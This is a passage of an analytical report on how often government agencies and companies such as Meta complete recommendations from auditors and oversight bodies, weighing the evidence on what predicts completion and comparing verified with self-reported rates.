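Evidence from Canada suggests that self-reports overstate completion by less. In New Brunswick, the implementation rate was 55 percent for recommendations that the provincial auditor general reviewed and 63 percent for those where the office relied on self-reports. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 87 percent of the self-reported claims of completion would have been true (55 ÷ 63). But the figures cover different years, so the gap could reflect a change in how much work departments did.

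Self-reported completion may be less reliable for cybersecurity recommendations than for others. In a statement carried by Medianet, a press release service, a member of the Australian parliament's audit committee said that the Auditor-General had found a "persistent optimism bias" in how agencies report their own compliance with security rules. That finding is about standing rules rather than recommendations, but it is consistent with the poor result at Colorado's IT agency. Security work often has many parts, and an organization can finish most of them and still leave a gap.

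These discounts are for cases where the recipient's word is the only evidence. They should not be applied to a rate like GAO's, because the auditor's staff have already checked the work. Judging by the Australian record, if an organization says it has finished but offers no proof, there is about a 58 percent chance that it has fully done so and about a 93 percent chance (67 ÷ 72) that it has taken at least some relevant action.

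## What predicts completion

Organizations complete some of the recommendations they accept far more readily than others. An outsider can judge several of the likely reasons when an organization accepts a recommendation, such as the cost of the work, who else must cooperate, how specific the wording is, and whether the reply names a person and a date. Others emerge only later, such as follow-up by the reviewer, pressure from legislators, and changes of staff.

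Most of the evidence on these predictors is correlational. If agencies that name an owner for each recommendation finish more of them, the owners may be helping to get the work done, or the agencies may be well run in general. A forecaster can treat a named owner as a good sign in either case, but a reviewer who wants to raise completion rates by requiring named owners needs to know which explanation is right.

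### Cost, difficulty and dependence on others

A costly recommendation competes with everything else the organization wants to pay for. A recommendation that needs another body's consent or a new law can stall even when the organization is willing to carry it out.

In January 2002 an inspector general criticized the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's work under a new tire safety law. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2017) follows four of the criticisms through later hearings and audits.

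| Problem | What a fix required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent decisions about recalls | Analysts checking each other's work | The inspector general praised the agency's response within two months |
| Late database of defect reports | A large computer system, with data from manufacturers | First phase finished nine months after a critical hearing, the last in mid-2004 |
| Late rule on tire-pressure warnings | A regulation for the whole car industry | Rule issued in June 2002, struck down in court, still unfinished in September 2004 |
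| Cost overruns | Spending less without harming other work | Still a problem in September 2004 |

The quickest fix was the one the agency's staff could make by changing how they worked. The agency missed the legal deadlines Congress had set for the database and the tire-pressure rule. Feinstein chose these cases to illustrate an argument about hearings, so they are examples of how difficulty can matter but don't measure its effect.

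The NTSB's records fit the same pattern. The board issued 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 through 2019, 131 of them to the FAA. By the end of January 2025, it had closed 80 acceptably and 29 unacceptably, and 69 were still open. More than half of the 187 concerned management, staffing or regulation. These recommendations and those about training each made up a larger share of the recommendations with an unacceptable status, open or closed, than of those with an acceptable one. These are simple counts with no statistical test. They also can't separate the difficulty of writing a regulation from the FAA's habits, because the FAA received most of the recommendations.

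Very negative wording was about twice as common in letters between the board and recipients when the recommendation had an unacceptable status. But the board writes sharper letters once a recipient has stalled, so the tone is probably a result of the failure rather than an early warning.

None of these records lists the cost of each recommendation. The FAA often cites cost in its letters when it resists an NTSB recommendation, but an organization may also cite cost when it dislikes a recommendation for other reasons.

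Where the cost is unknown, a problem's history may be a rough substitute. In Feinstein's data, problems that drew no congressional hearing had a 41 percent chance of recurring the next year. The predicted chance was 33 percent for those that critics had raised only once in the first year. Feinstein suggests that problems that attract repeated criticism may be harder to solve. A reviewer should therefore lower the forecast of completion if earlier reviewers reported the same defect.

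### Specific wording

When a recommendation is specific, the recipient knows what to do and a reviewer can check the result more easily. GAO's manual recommends specific wording for both reasons, but there is little direct evidence that it raises completion rates.

The closest experiments tested how to phrase a request to officials. In an Australian trial described in OECD's *BPA to comply with guidelines*, 20,753 public servants received one of four emails asking them to update their personal details. Of those sent the more effective versions, 5.5 percent had a disability on record, compared with 5.2 percent of those sent a plain, concise email. The difference was statistically significant but very small. The trial tested how attractive or easy the request seemed, rather than how precisely it defined the action.

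Specific wording can lower the verified completion rate. In 2023, Colorado's auditors asked the state's IT agency to set minimum security requirements for several activities, including audit logging, session timeouts and the frequency of data backups. Two years later the agency said it had finished, but the auditors graded the work partly implemented. One reason was that the agency hadn't told them which of its standards would cover timeouts and backups. If the recommendation had only asked for "stronger security standards", the auditors might have graded the same work fully implemented.

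### A named owner and a date

ANAO's theory is that "things get done when someone is responsible for doing them." A named person has to explain any delay, and if there is a set date, people know when to ask whether the work is done.

The main example in the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audit is the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority, which regulates farm chemicals and animal medicines. The authority made its deputy chief executive accountable for audit recommendations in general but did not always record who would carry out each one. ANAO found that the authority had implemented the recommendations for which responsibility was clearer. This is encouraging, but the audit covered only 23 recommendations at four agencies. The authority may also have found it easier to assign owners to simple tasks, which it would have finished anyway.

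The Department of Defence had written plans for 12 of the 14 audit office recommendations that ANAO examined, and a senior officer had to endorse each plan. It had no plans for the 18 parliamentary recommendations. Defence fully or largely implemented 79 percent of the audit recommendations and 56 percent of the parliamentary ones.

That gap of 23 percentage points rests on small numbers, with success on 11 of 14 audit recommendations and 10 of 18 parliamentary ones. If both types were equally likely to succeed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favor of the audit recommendations about 16 percent of the time. The gap also depends on counting "largely implemented" as success. Under the stricter rule that the forecast for AI developers uses, Defence completed seven of the 14 audit recommendations (50 percent) and eight of the 18 parliamentary ones (44 percent), a gap of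 about 6 percentage points. Plans may have helped Defence largely implement recommendations without helping it complete them.

Target dates were a poor guide to when Defence would finish. Of the 13 audit recommendations with recorded dates, the department closed three by the original date or an approved extension. It closed the late ones an average of 61 days after the deadline. A promised date is a sign that someone has planned the work, but the work is likely to run late.

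### Follow-up and public tracking

Follow-up can remind busy people about a task. It can also make them expect that someone will notice if they don't do it.

Two surveys link follow-up to completion. *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations* (Kwamena Aikins, 2012) surveyed heads of local government audit offices. Managers adopted more recommendations where auditors documented and tracked them and verified the work in follow-up audits. Adoption was also associated with auditors' professional qualifications, diligence and relations with the managers they audited. But the information came from the auditors, who have reason to believe that good auditing works.

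Dain and Rahmat (2017), in *Factors Influencing Public Sector Auditees on Implementing Audit Recommendations*, surveyed 226 Malaysian officials responsible for carrying out recommendations. They measured officials' intention to act separately from implementation and found different predictors for each.

| Possible influence | Linked to intention? | Linked to implementation? |
|---|---|---|
| Official's own attitude | Yes | No |
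| Media | Yes | No |
| Audit committee | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability index, which rates agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors | No | Yes |
| Follow-up audits | No | Yes |
| Auditor General's dashboard | No | Yes |

Officials with a favorable attitude were more likely to intend to act, but follow-up audits and the dashboard were linked to whether they acted. This supports treating agreement and completion as separate events with partly separate causes. Because this is a survey, a well-run agency could produce both good follow-up and good results, and officials may overstate what they have implemented.

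Follow-up does not guarantee completion. Chile's national audit office created follow-up units in 2012 and in 2016 launched a program to help agencies comply. Agencies still addressed only about half of the problems found in its compliance audits from 2015 to 2020, according to the OECD's *What drives the impact of Supreme Audit Institutions*. The rate might have been lower without the units, but there is no comparison group to test this.

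### Randomized trials

A randomized trial could separate the effect of follow-up from the effects of other differences between organizations. Two projects have published proposals for getting more audit recommendations completed. Their methods could be tested in such a trial, but neither project published results.

In 2018, municipalities in Kosovo had not implemented 33 percent of 586 audit recommendations at all. *Implementing Municipal Audit Recommendations*, by the behavioral science organization ideas42, proposed changes to the audit report and to the action plan that a municipality writes in reply. The changes included clearer language, a named individual for each recommendation, recognition for those who finish, and reminders. ideas42 calls these ideas preliminary and says they need testing.

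The Chilean plan was to hold a meeting to explain the findings before follow-up begins and to make deadlines more flexible. In *Piloting a meeting to explain audit findings*, the OECD suggested comparing three groups of municipal audits, one with neither change, one with only the meeting, and one with both. The OECD expected the audit office to have too few audits under way for a randomized trial.

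A trial would be practical for a larger office. Suppose that agencies complete 50 percent of recommendations within two years and that better follow-up would raise this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, each group would need about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² = 384 recommendations

Two such groups would make up less than half of the 1,833 recommendations that GAO issued in fiscal 2025. The groups would need to be larger in practice, because recommendations to the same agency tend to succeed or fail together, but the recommendations GAO normally issues in one or two years would probably be enough for the trial.

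#### Trials on simpler duties

Published trials have tested reminders on easier tasks, mostly filing documents. A 2025 trial in Italy covered 8,283 public bodies that had not yet posted a required annual plan on a central website. One group received a single standard reminder. The other received four redesigned reminders over three weeks. The last was an official letter from the head of the responsible department to the bodies that had still not posted a plan.

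By the end of May, 2,814 bodies in the group with redesigned reminders had published their plans, 23 percent more than the 2,278 in the other group. If the groups were the same size, the publication rates were about 68 and 55 percent.

The redesigned message had already done better after the first round, when each group had received one reminder, though much of the overall gain could have come from sending more reminders. The least effective reminder gave step-by-step instructions for using the website. Most recipients already knew how to use it, but many had forgotten their passwords, which the instructions didn't help with.

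In Peru, Dustan, Hernandez-Agramonte and Maldonado (2023) sent text messages to officials in charge of school maintenance. Some were simple reminders, while others stressed monitoring, what other officials do, public disclosure or the risk of an audit. Expense reporting rose by 3.9 percentage points from 74 percent, and every type of message worked, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Text Message Campaigns to Improve Civil Servant Service Delivery*. The results did not differ significantly between types, so there is no sign that audit warnings worked better than simple reminders.

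A trial in the Australian state of Victoria tested a letter that asked 307 secondary schools to share student data with the health department and included a sheet for planning how to do it. Of the schools sent the letter, 42 percent shared the data, compared with 31 percent of those not sent it.

These are the only results here that clearly show cause and effect. They suggest that officials sometimes fail to act because they forgot the request or didn't notice it. That may also explain some unfinished audit recommendations, especially small ones. But reminders could have a much smaller effect on a two-year software project, because they can't supply money or engineers.

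### Leadership priorities

Leaders' priorities should strongly affect which recommendations are completed, because leaders decide which work gets staff and money, but the evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. In a Belgian study that OECD summarizes, Desmedt and Pattyn (2015) found that audits had more impact where recommendations ranked high among managers' priorities, where officials and politicians wanted change, and where auditors and agencies communicated openly.

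Leaders' priorities are hard to measure before the outcome is known. If an agency finishes the work, people tend to conclude that its leaders cared about it, and if it doesn't, that they had other priorities. A study that asks about priorities afterward may find a strong link between priorities and completion for that reason alone.

Even a clear reminder from a senior official may have little lasting effect. In August 2019, after ANAO's first audit of how agencies handle recommendations, Australia's most senior public servant wrote to the head of every department, reminding them to make sure that agreed parliamentary recommendations were carried out. In the next six audits, the share of recommendations fully implemented ranged from 26 to 100 percent, and it was below 50 percent in each of the last three. No one knows what the results would have been without the letter.

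### Pressure from legislators and the media

A public hearing can embarrass an agency's leaders, and it carries an implied threat of new laws or a smaller budget. Feinstein measured the effect of hearings using records instead of opinions, so of the studies covered here, this one is the closest to a regression on actual completion.

Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of US federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. They came from inspector general reports, GAO's lists of top challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Congressional committees held hearings on 5,202 of them within a year. Because committees may choose unusual problems, Feinstein matched each of these with a criticism that had no hearing but came from the same subject area and the same two-year Congress. The paired criticisms were also close on nine other factors, including press attention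 and the political leanings of the agency and committee.

Problems recurred 33.3 percent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one. The difference is 7.6 percentage points, so holding hearings on 100 problems would stop about eight from recurring the next year. For the most politically prominent problems, the estimated effect was somewhat smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

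The matching makes a causal effect more plausible but doesn't prove one. Committees may prefer problems they expect an agency to fix, for reasons the 11 factors don't capture. The study also measures recurrence loosely, counting a problem as recurring if one of the sources criticized the same agency in the same one of only 42 subject areas during the following year. An agency could fix one fault in its grant program and count as a failure because of another, or ignore a fault and count as a success because no one wrote about it again.

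Trials of audits in general also suggest that outside pressure matters. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* reviewed 20 randomized evaluations and one other study, mostly from low- and middle-income countries. Audits did more to reduce misuse of public money and improve legal compliance where punishment was credible and where news coverage and elections amplified the results. Those studies measured changes in behavior, not whether agencies carried out particular recommendations. In the Malaysian survey, the media was linked only to intention, so press coverage may do more to encourage promises than to get the work finished.

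### Staff turnover and reorganization

When the person who agreed to a recommendation leaves, the successor may not know about it or may not want to carry it out. In Australia, responsibility for the code of conduct for lobbyists moved from the prime minister's department to the Attorney-General's Department, along with an unfinished audit recommendation. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that no one had planned, at any stage of the move, how to carry out the recommendation. The Attorney-General's Department first reported progress to its audit committee 15 months after taking over.

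A change of leaders could also help, because a new manager has less reason to defend old practices. The only evidence is individual cases, which don't show which effect is more common.

### Colorado's IT security items

The unfinished security work at Colorado's IT agency, which is part of the Governor's Office, involves nearly all of these predictors. In June 2024 the Governor's Office had not finished 76 of the 285 recommendations it had accepted over five years, or 27 percent. A year later the official count was 22 of 214, or 10 percent. Restoring the 47 unfinished items missing from that count raises the share to:

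(22 + 47) ÷ 214 = 32 percent

So the unfinished share probably rose.

For the 22 items on the official list, the median gap between the original deadline and the latest one was 16 months. The oldest item was a weakness in system security that auditors first reported in fiscal 2014. The agency was due to fix it by the end of 2015, but by June 2025 it had moved the date to January 2026, a delay of 121 months. Auditors rated it a material weakness, their most serious grade, and still classed it as not implemented. A deadline and a public record of delay were not enough to get it fixed. The technical details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix was expensive, difficult or just neglected.

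More is public about the May 2023 audit's recommendations on IT governance, several of which depended on other agencies. Auditors had asked the IT agency to work with other agencies to decide which computer systems mattered most, so that staff would know what to restore first after a major failure. The IT agency created four tiers, ranging from systems whose failure could endanger lives to those that could be down for long periods without serious harm. As evidence that it had consulted the other agencies, it supplied a meeting agenda that set aside 15 minutes for the subject, but no notes or attendance list. When auditors asked who was responsible for each application, it provided records only for itself and one other agency.

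It was also unclear who was responsible for what inside the IT agency. Its schedule included a monthly check on whether people were following security policies, but auditors could not tell who was supposed to do it. When they asked, the agency said it had removed the check from the schedule.

In another case, the agency agreed in 2023 to train other agencies' staff in their security responsibilities. By 2025, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor, it no longer planned to, even though its own new policies gave those staff such responsibilities.

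Leadership turnover may have contributed. David Edinger became director in the months after the 2023 audit and inherited the agency's promises, and the next director will inherit a longer list. Edinger was due to leave in June 2026, at about the time the agency laid off 173 people, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Governor’s information technology office lays off 173 people*.

The agency disputes much of this account. CBS News' *New audit raises questions about State of Colorado's vulnerability to cyberattacks* reports that Edinger told legislators the agency had implemented 71 of the recommendations but had not documented the work well enough. Edinger also said that someone had been in charge of tracking compliance for many years. Poor records could explain some of the low grades, but not the missing training, which the agency had decided against.

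#### What pressure changed

In January 2026, the agency rejected 37 of the auditors' 85 new recommendations. Legislators questioned its leaders that month and again in March. By the March hearing, the agency had agreed or partly agreed with all but one recommendation, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Legislative Audit Committee March 25, 2026, Minutes* (2026). A legislator at that hearing moved to bar the agency from spending certain leftover technology funds until it filed a certified report on its repairs, but withdrew the motion.

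Two months of pressure reversed 36 refusals, but the agency may not complete those items. It had agreed to most of the 2023 recommendations without such pressure, yet auditors rechecked 71 and confirmed only 10 as fully done. Because the agency accepted the 36 reluctantly, they are probably less likely to be completed than recommendations it accepted at once.

Legislators then created longer-lasting pressure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Enhance Security of Office of Information Technology* requires the agency's chief information security officer to file a written compliance report. If the report lists an audit recommendation still unresolved two or more years after its deadline, a legislative committee can request a special security audit. The governor signed the act on June 2, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill page of the same name (2026). The act should eventually allow a useful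 before-and-after comparison, though the new director and the layoffs will make the cause of any change hard to identify.

### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks the predictors by the strength of the evidence, not by the likely size of their effects.

| Rank | Predictor | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow-up and public tracking | Randomized trials of reminders for simpler duties, and surveys by Kwamena Aikins and Dain and Rahmat | Moderate for small tasks, weak for large ones |
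| 2 | Pressure from legislators or media | Feinstein's matched comparison of 14,431 criticisms | Moderate for hearings, weak for media |
| 3 | Dependence on others or new law | NTSB records and individual cases | Weak to moderate |
| 4 | Named owner and date | Two Australian agencies with few recommendations | Weak |
| 5 | Cost and technical difficulty | Individual cases and repeated criticism as a rough substitute | Weak |
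| 6 | Leadership priorities | One Belgian study | Weak |
| 7 | Specific wording | Trials of how to phrase other requests | Very weak |
| 8 | Staff turnover and reorganization | Individual cases | Very weak |

Cost ranks fifth because no one has measured it well. It could easily matter more than any of the four factors ranked above it, and a forecaster who knows that a recommendation needs a year of engineering should give that more weight than whether it has a named owner.

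The predictors also overlap. An organization that names owners is likely to track progress and report to an audit committee too, so a forecaster who raised the estimate separately for each would count the same good management three times. The measured effects are about 4 percentage points for text reminders in Peru, 8 for congressional hearings, and perhaps 13 for repeated reminders in Italy. None of these figures is for completion of an agreed recommendation, so an adjustment of more than about 10 points for follow-up and outside pressure combined would need evidence specific to the case.

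## How private companies respond to outside recommendations

Most of the completion rates so far come from government agencies, which, unlike most private companies, answer to legislatures that control their budgets. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board send recommendations to companies, but a technology company with a long public record would be a closer match for an AI developer. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has answered more than 300 recommendations from an outside board since 2021, though the law doesn't require it to carry out any of them.

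### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) announced an Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. Users who lose an appeal within the company can take their case to the Board, and Meta must follow the ruling on that post unless doing so could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies and systems. Meta can refuse these, but it must reply publicly within 60 days.

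Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has committed. In 2024 it added $30 million to keep the Board running through 2027. The members reach their own decisions, but the Board promotes itself as a model for other companies, which gives it a reason to present its record favorably.

In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta said it would act. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues write in *Burden of Proof* that the Board therefore couldn't tell how much Meta had done, or whether the company had misread the request. For example, when the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, Meta promised to keep looking for ways to describe its work on COVID-19 misinformation. In July 2021 the Board created a committee to follow up on recommendations, and it hired a team to collect evidence. It also began to ask for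 one change at a time and to state in advance what would count as completion.

### From 80 percent to 19 percent

By the end of 2025, Meta had replied to 326 Oversight Board recommendations, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The company has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80 percent of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, published in August 2025, has a similar headline figure. It counts 74 percent of 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work the company already does.

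Both figures combine finished work with plans. The annual report also has a table that separates the two, showing each recommendation's status as of August 18, 2025. The percentages below are shares of that table's total.

| Status | Number | Share of 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, shown by published information | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, shown by published information | 47 | 15% |
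| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it is done or already standard practice, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after Meta studied whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, not 317, possibly because two recommendations were still waiting for Meta's first reply. The first four rows make up 77 percent of the total (243 ÷ 315), not 74 percent, and the annual report doesn't explain the difference.

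Meta has fully implemented 19 percent of the recommendations and at least partly implemented 34 percent (107 of 315). These are the only two rates based on evidence the Board has seen.

The Board has described the record more generously elsewhere. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, says Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. That can be true only if nearly all the unfinished and unproven items count as implemented. The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), says 60 percent of more than 250 recommendations have been implemented or are in progress, but that count may be out of date.

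### What Meta agrees to

Meta sorts its replies to the Oversight Board's recommendations into five types. Its public list, *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated on June 5, 2026, gives the type of reply for each recommendation. Meta answered 38 recommendations between July 2025 and that date. The count below was not made by Meta.

| Meta's reply | Number | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 6 | The whole action |
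| Implementing in part | 13 | Some work related to the recommendation |
| Assessing feasibility | 13 | A decision later |
| Work Meta already does | 5 | Nothing new |
| No further action | 1 | Nothing |

Meta was implementing or exploring 32 of the 38 recommendations (84 percent), close to its 80 percent for the whole record. But 13 of those 32 were marked "assessing feasibility", which is much like the agreement in principle that ANAO does not count unless it comes with a specific action. Without those 13, Meta accepted 19 of the 38 (50 percent), and only six (16 percent) in full. By comparison, Australian agencies fully agree with more than 90 percent of audit recommendations.

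Meta therefore fully agrees with recommendations less often than government agencies do. One likely reason is that an agency and its auditor settle many disagreements before publication, while Meta responds to recommendations the Oversight Board has already published. Because full agreement is rarer at Meta, it may also be a better sign there than at an agency that a recommendation will be carried out. Testing this would require completion rates for each type of reply.

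Seven of the 38 came from one set of replies on May 8, 2026, mostly about AI-generated content. Meta accepted none of the seven in full. It refused to write a separate policy for AI-generated content. It agreed in part to show users where content came from, to invest in better detection tools, and to attach invisible watermarks to the output of its own AI tools. It was assessing two others and said it already did the last. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

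None of the 38 recommendations was marked "complete" by June 5, 2026. Most were only a few months old, but Meta had answered 12 of them 8 to 10 months earlier, and some others before that. On June 20, 2025, Meta replied to a recommendation to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy, and 50 weeks later it was still assessing whether this was feasible. Deleting a word takes no engineering, so the delay probably reflects reluctance or internal disagreement. The list could be out of date if Meta updates most statuses only in its half-yearly reports, but it suggests that few recommendations are completed within a year of Meta's reply.

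### When Meta marks a recommendation complete

Meta uses "complete" to mean that it has done what its own reply promised, in full or in part. Meta marks 21 of 89 progress updates complete in an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025. Eight of the 21 concern transparency, and Meta had agreed to carry out at least six of those eight only in part.

Two of the six concern CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that outsiders used to study public posts. When Meta replaced it with the Content Library, the Board asked the company to give CrowdTangle's former users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when it had a full list of those users and saw that at least 75 percent had received access in time. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete.

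The Board also asked Meta to make sure the Content Library was at least as useful as CrowdTangle. To meet this standard, at least 75 percent of researchers and other users surveyed had to say they could continue their work, with the first results due by early 2025. Meta's closing update describes new features and conversations with users but gives no survey results.

Australian agencies also closed recommendations that they had only partly carried out. Meta is more open about this. It labels the work as partial and prints the Board's test beside its own account, so readers without access to the company's files can see that the test was not met.

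In another of the six, the Board had asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta closed the recommendation by pointing to reports it publishes under EU law, which cover only EU countries. Meta seems to have produced the data because the law required it, and only where the law applies.

### How Meta compares with government agencies

The Board's evidence allows a rough check of Meta's claims of completion. Meta said it had done, or was already doing, 154 of the recommendations in the Board's table (60 + 47 + 47), and the Board could confirm 60 of these in full, or 39 percent. The corresponding figure in the first six Australian audits was 58 percent.

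The two figures measure slightly different things because Australian auditors could search the agencies' files, while the Board depends on Meta to supply or publish proof. Meta often hesitates to share data, citing privacy and security, and sometimes doesn't collect what the Board wants. If Meta had fully carried out all 47 unproven items, the confirmed share would rise from 39 to 69 percent (107 ÷ 154). That range includes the Australian result, so the figures don't clearly show that Meta's self-reports are less accurate than an agency's.

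Meta has also become better at proving what it did. In December 2023, Shiffman and colleagues found evidence of full or partial implementation for about 59 percent of the recommendations Meta said it had dealt with. By August 2025, the share was 69 percent.

#### An upper limit for older recommendations

The 19 percent in the Board's table is not a cohort rate, because it includes recommendations that were only months old. The older ones can be separated roughly. The Board had issued 242 recommendations by December 11, 2023, so all of those were at least 20 months old when it made the table. Suppose that every fully implemented recommendation came from this older group, and every refused, omitted or reframed one too. These assumptions favor Meta as much as possible. The rate for recommendations it had not refused would then be:

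60 ÷ (242 − 12 − 34 − 26) = 60 ÷ 170 = 35 percent

The true rate must be lower, since some of the 60 are surely newer. The comparable estimates after 24 months were 53 percent for accepted GAO recommendations and 49 percent for Australian ones. Many of the Board's recommendations had been open much longer than that.

However, this calculation treats every partial case as a failure. The forecast for AI developers counts only the accepted part of a recommendation, and Meta often accepts only a part, so some of the 47 partial cases would count as successes. Counting all of them as successes raises the upper limit to 63 percent (107 ÷ 170). Meta's verified rate could be anywhere from far below the government rates to about the same.

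#### Which recommendations Meta finishes

Meta has made more progress on recommendations to reword its public content rules than on recommendations to change how it enforces them. In December 2023, 51 percent of the fully or partly implemented recommendations concerned the wording of the rules and 29 percent concerned enforcement. Among recommendations still in progress, 28 percent concerned wording and 47 percent concerned enforcement. Enforcement changes take longer because they involve several teams and computer systems. They are also harder to prove, because the rules are public but only Meta can show how its reviewers apply them.

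An AI developer would face both problems with many safety recommendations. A log of changes to safety settings, for example, is an internal system, and an outsider can't confirm that it exists without the company's help.

Meta has completed some large changes that the Board recommended. The Board first asked Meta to align the rules for Facebook and Instagram in January 2021. Meta had not done so almost three years later, but the Board's annual report lists a unified set of rules among the changes Meta made in 2024 or early 2025. Meta moved faster on AI labels, which it introduced in May 2024 after the Board reviewed an altered video of President Biden. During 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. No law required Meta to follow the Board's advice in either case.

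A completion rate also leaves out the decisions a company makes without asking its reviewer. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program, and the Board complained three months later that the company had acted "hastily". Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, believes moderation on Meta's platforms has become worse since the Board began. If Penfrat is right, Meta could carry out most of the Board's recommendations and still leave users less protected than before.

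### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms and search engines to respond to outside recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google (2025) explains in its reply to one such audit. If the result is not fully positive, the company must take the necessary measures to carry out the auditor's recommendations, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of online advertising. The company lists those measures in an implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation, but must justify the refusal in the same report.

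Auditors give a separate opinion on each legal obligation. The table shows the results from *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, one of the firms that carry out these audits.

| Opinion | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of audit opinions with any criticism fell from 28 to 21 percent between the first and second rounds. This is at most weak evidence that companies fixed some of what the auditors found. It can't be used as an implementation rate, because the second round includes four platforms that had not been audited before, and the percentages appear to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. New problems can also offset repairs in the overall share. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion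 in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second.

Some problems have persisted. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43 percent of reports included a negative opinion on that duty, and KPMG found "limited evidence of durable remediation". But negative opinions on recommendation algorithms disappeared.

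Individual companies publish their own accounts of their progress. Meta (2024) reported in November that it had dealt with two findings from its first audit and was working on the other three. It had made both fixes by April 2024, before the audit reports came out. The three open findings required Meta only to add information to a public report, such as a breakdown of its actions by type of violation.

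*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes most of the auditors' recommendations about risks to society as vague and procedural. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search asked for clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. A company could satisfy such a request by writing a document, which is how some Australian agencies closed recommendations too early. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) also found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess risks to society in any depth.

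#### How X replaced its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, received the harshest first-round audit. FTI Consulting finished the audit on August 27, 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). FTI concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Among other gaps, X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed but did not provide it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties. It argued that the European Commission, which enforces the law, was already investigating the same issues and might reach a different conclusion. X then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO withheld an opinion where the Commission had an open investigation, as an industry group it belongs to advises auditors to do. Of the 19 services that had been through both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

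In the second round, KPMG gave no negative opinion on any of X's individual obligations. The earlier criticisms of X's risk assessments no longer appeared in the results, although X had refused to act on them. Anyone who uses audit results to forecast whether recommendations will be carried out needs to check whether the same auditor tested the same duty again.

The threat of a fine did not change X's reply. The Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it was still investigating whether X had met the duties on which FTI had criticized it. By KPMG's count, the Commission had by then sent 58 requests for information under the law, opened 15 investigations and concluded three of them, one with a fine. A company that refuses a recommendation is therefore unlikely to face a penalty within 12 or 24 months, even though the law allows one.

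### Audit firms and drug makers

US regulators use other kinds of pressure on two older industries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. When inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the firm has 12 months by law to address the criticism. The PCAOB keeps the criticism confidential unless the firm fails to address it to the board's satisfaction in that time.

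This arrangement comes close to the test in the forecast for AI developers, since an outside body decides whether the firm acted within 12 months. The firm also has a clear reason to finish on time, because clients and competitors will read whatever the PCAOB publishes. But the PCAOB publishes only the failures, so a forecaster would need to know how many criticisms firms resolved in private to calculate a rate. The PCAOB can also accept good progress as enough, so a firm may not have fully fixed a problem that stays confidential.

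Drug makers' follow-up studies allow a comparison between binding and voluntary promises. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it often wants the manufacturer to study the drug further. The FDA can require some of these studies by law and can seek fines if the company doesn't do them. The company agrees in writing to do others that no law requires. The FDA tracks the progress of both kinds.

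If companies finished more of the required studies than the voluntary ones, that would suggest that legal force matters, but the FDA uses its legal power largely for serious safety questions, which may need longer and harder trials. A fair comparison would match studies by type and age. It would also count finished studies instead of those on schedule, because a study counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes, even if it hasn't begun.

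### Penalty, publicity and verification

The cases differ in what a company risks by not acting, what outsiders can see, and who decides whether the work is done.

| Case | Penalty for not acting | What the public sees | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and the Oversight Board | None | The recommendation, Meta's reply and the Board's grade | The Board, with evidence from Meta |
| Large platforms in the EU | A fine if the Commission finds that the company broke the law | The audit and the company's reply, without confidential parts | An auditor that the company hires |
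| US audit firms | Publication of the criticism | Only what the firm failed to address in time | The PCAOB |
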